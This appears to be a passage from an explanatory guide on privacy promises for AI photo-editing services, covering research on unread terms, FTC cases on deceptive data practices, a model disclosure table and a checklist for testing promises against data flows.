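In a study published in 2020, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the network to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Nearly all the students (98%) missed these clauses, though students signing up for an unfamiliar network may be less careful than professionals uploading a client's work.

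Many people also lack the background knowledge to understand what they read. In 2023, Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave 2,014 US adults 17 true-or-false statements about how companies use personal data and what the law allows. About 77% got nine or fewer right, while guessing would average eight or nine.

A provider therefore can't assume that users who clicked "agree" know about an exception. The most important facts should appear next to the button that uploads the photo. The full terms still matter because a few people read them and can quickly tell others, as Migaj did with VSCO's.

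### When a broken promise becomes unlawful

US law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, so an editor that promised immediate deletion but kept photos for 24 hours could break the law by accident. Disclosing the 24-hour period in the fine print might not be enough to correct the misleading promise.

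In 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it wouldn't apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, although it was on by default for most of them. It also alleged that the company had used faces from users' photos to develop its technology, and had kept photos from deactivated accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. A provider that trains on photos without proper permission can therefore lose the model as well as the data.

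In 2020, the FTC announced a settlement with Zoom, almost three years before the dispute over Zoom's AI terms. The FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for meetings while holding keys that could have let it access the meetings.

Changing a promise can also be unlawful if the company applies the change to data it already holds. In 2004, the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had rented out customers' information after promising not to and then rewritten its privacy policy to allow this. In 2023, the FTC brought a similar case against the genetic testing company 1Health, alleging that it had changed its policy, without notifying existing customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with more kinds of companies.

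In February 2024, the FTC warned AI companies that it might be unfair or deceptive to start training on people's data and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms. The warning isn't a binding rule, and because the companies in these cases settled, no court ruled on the FTC's arguments. But a provider would be taking a serious risk if it promised never to train on uploads, changed its terms, and then trained on photos it had already collected.

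In its 2024 dispute, Adobe described its rights badly, but the reports don't show that it trained generative AI on customers' files or broke an earlier promise. Confusing terms can damage a company's reputation even if they are lawful.

The FTC has also questioned AI companies directly. In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law, including through unfair or deceptive privacy practices. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer AI chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they use or share personal information from people's conversations. An inquiry doesn't show that a company broke the law, but a provider should be ready to produce records that support its privacy promises.

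In the EU, the GDPR requires a company to tell people why it is using their data and restricts reuse of that data for incompatible purposes. Adding a sentence to the terms doesn't by itself exempt a provider from these rules.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a photo editor takes a license to use people's photos for "operating, developing, and improving the Service", as WeTransfer does with their files. Users can't tell from this whether anyone will look at a photo, how long the provider will keep it, or whether it will train a model. If the editor follows the retention schedule suggested earlier, it could replace the clause with these statements:

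| Subject | What the terms could say |
|---|---|
| Operation | When you click "Generate", we receive your instruction, the area you selected and some of the picture around it. You give us permission to copy and change this material only to make your edit and to do what these terms describe. |
| Inspection | Our software checks every instruction, upload and result for child sexual abuse material and for sexual images made without consent. You can't turn this check off. |
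| Human review | Our staff look at your photo only if our software flags it, you appeal or ask for help with it, you let us train on it, or the law requires it. If a reviewer finds apparent child sexual abuse material, we report the image and your account details to NCMEC, which may pass them to the police. |
| Retention | We delete the upload and our working copy of the result when the edit ends, or within an hour if it fails. If you save a result, we delete it within 30 days of you deleting it. We keep a record of each safety check, without the image, for 30 days. We delete flagged images after 7 days unless you appeal or we report them. We keep reported material for one year. A court or the police may require us to keep material longer. |
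| Training | We don't train any model, including our safety detectors, on your photos or on anything we derive from them unless you agree. Rating a result doesn't count as agreeing. If you agree, we keep the photo for up to a year. You can change your mind, but we can't remove the photo from models we have already trained. |
| Changes | We will ask you before we use photos we already hold in a new way. |

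This is much longer than the original clause, but people can check whether each statement is true. If an engineer later adds a 24-hour cache, the retention statement becomes false, and the company has to change either the cache or the promise. Another provider shouldn't copy these statements unless its service works the same way.

Few users will read the table, so the app also needs a short notice beside the button: "This edit sends part of your photo to our servers. Software checks it for abuse, and a person may look at it if the software flags it." The notice could link to the retention and training rules.

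### Checking a promise against the data flow

The reviewer should compare the promises with the service before launch, and again whenever the company changes the app, the model or the terms. They should use harmless test photos and keep dated copies of every document, including the pop-ups and help pages.

| Promise | What to check | Sign of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| "Your photo stays on your device" | Make the edit offline, then watch the app's network traffic online | The edit fails offline, or the app uploads image data |
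| "We receive only the area you select" | Make the same selection in a small photo and a large one | The upload grows with the whole photo |
| "We delete your photo after the edit" | Look for copies in the history and file library, then ask about caches, logs and backups | A copy outlasts the promised period |
| "People see only flagged photos" | Read the rules for support, feedback, beta features and partner models | Any of them allows review of unflagged photos |
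| "We don't train on your content" | Look up "train" and "content", and check the rules for captions, ratings and safety detectors | The company can train on something derived from the photo |
| "You choose whether to help us improve" | Open the privacy settings in a new account | The setting is already on |
| "We don't share your photo" | List every company whose servers receive it | A partner or contractor receives a readable copy |
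| "We don't currently do this" | Ask how the company will treat existing photos if its policy changes | It can apply the new rule without asking |
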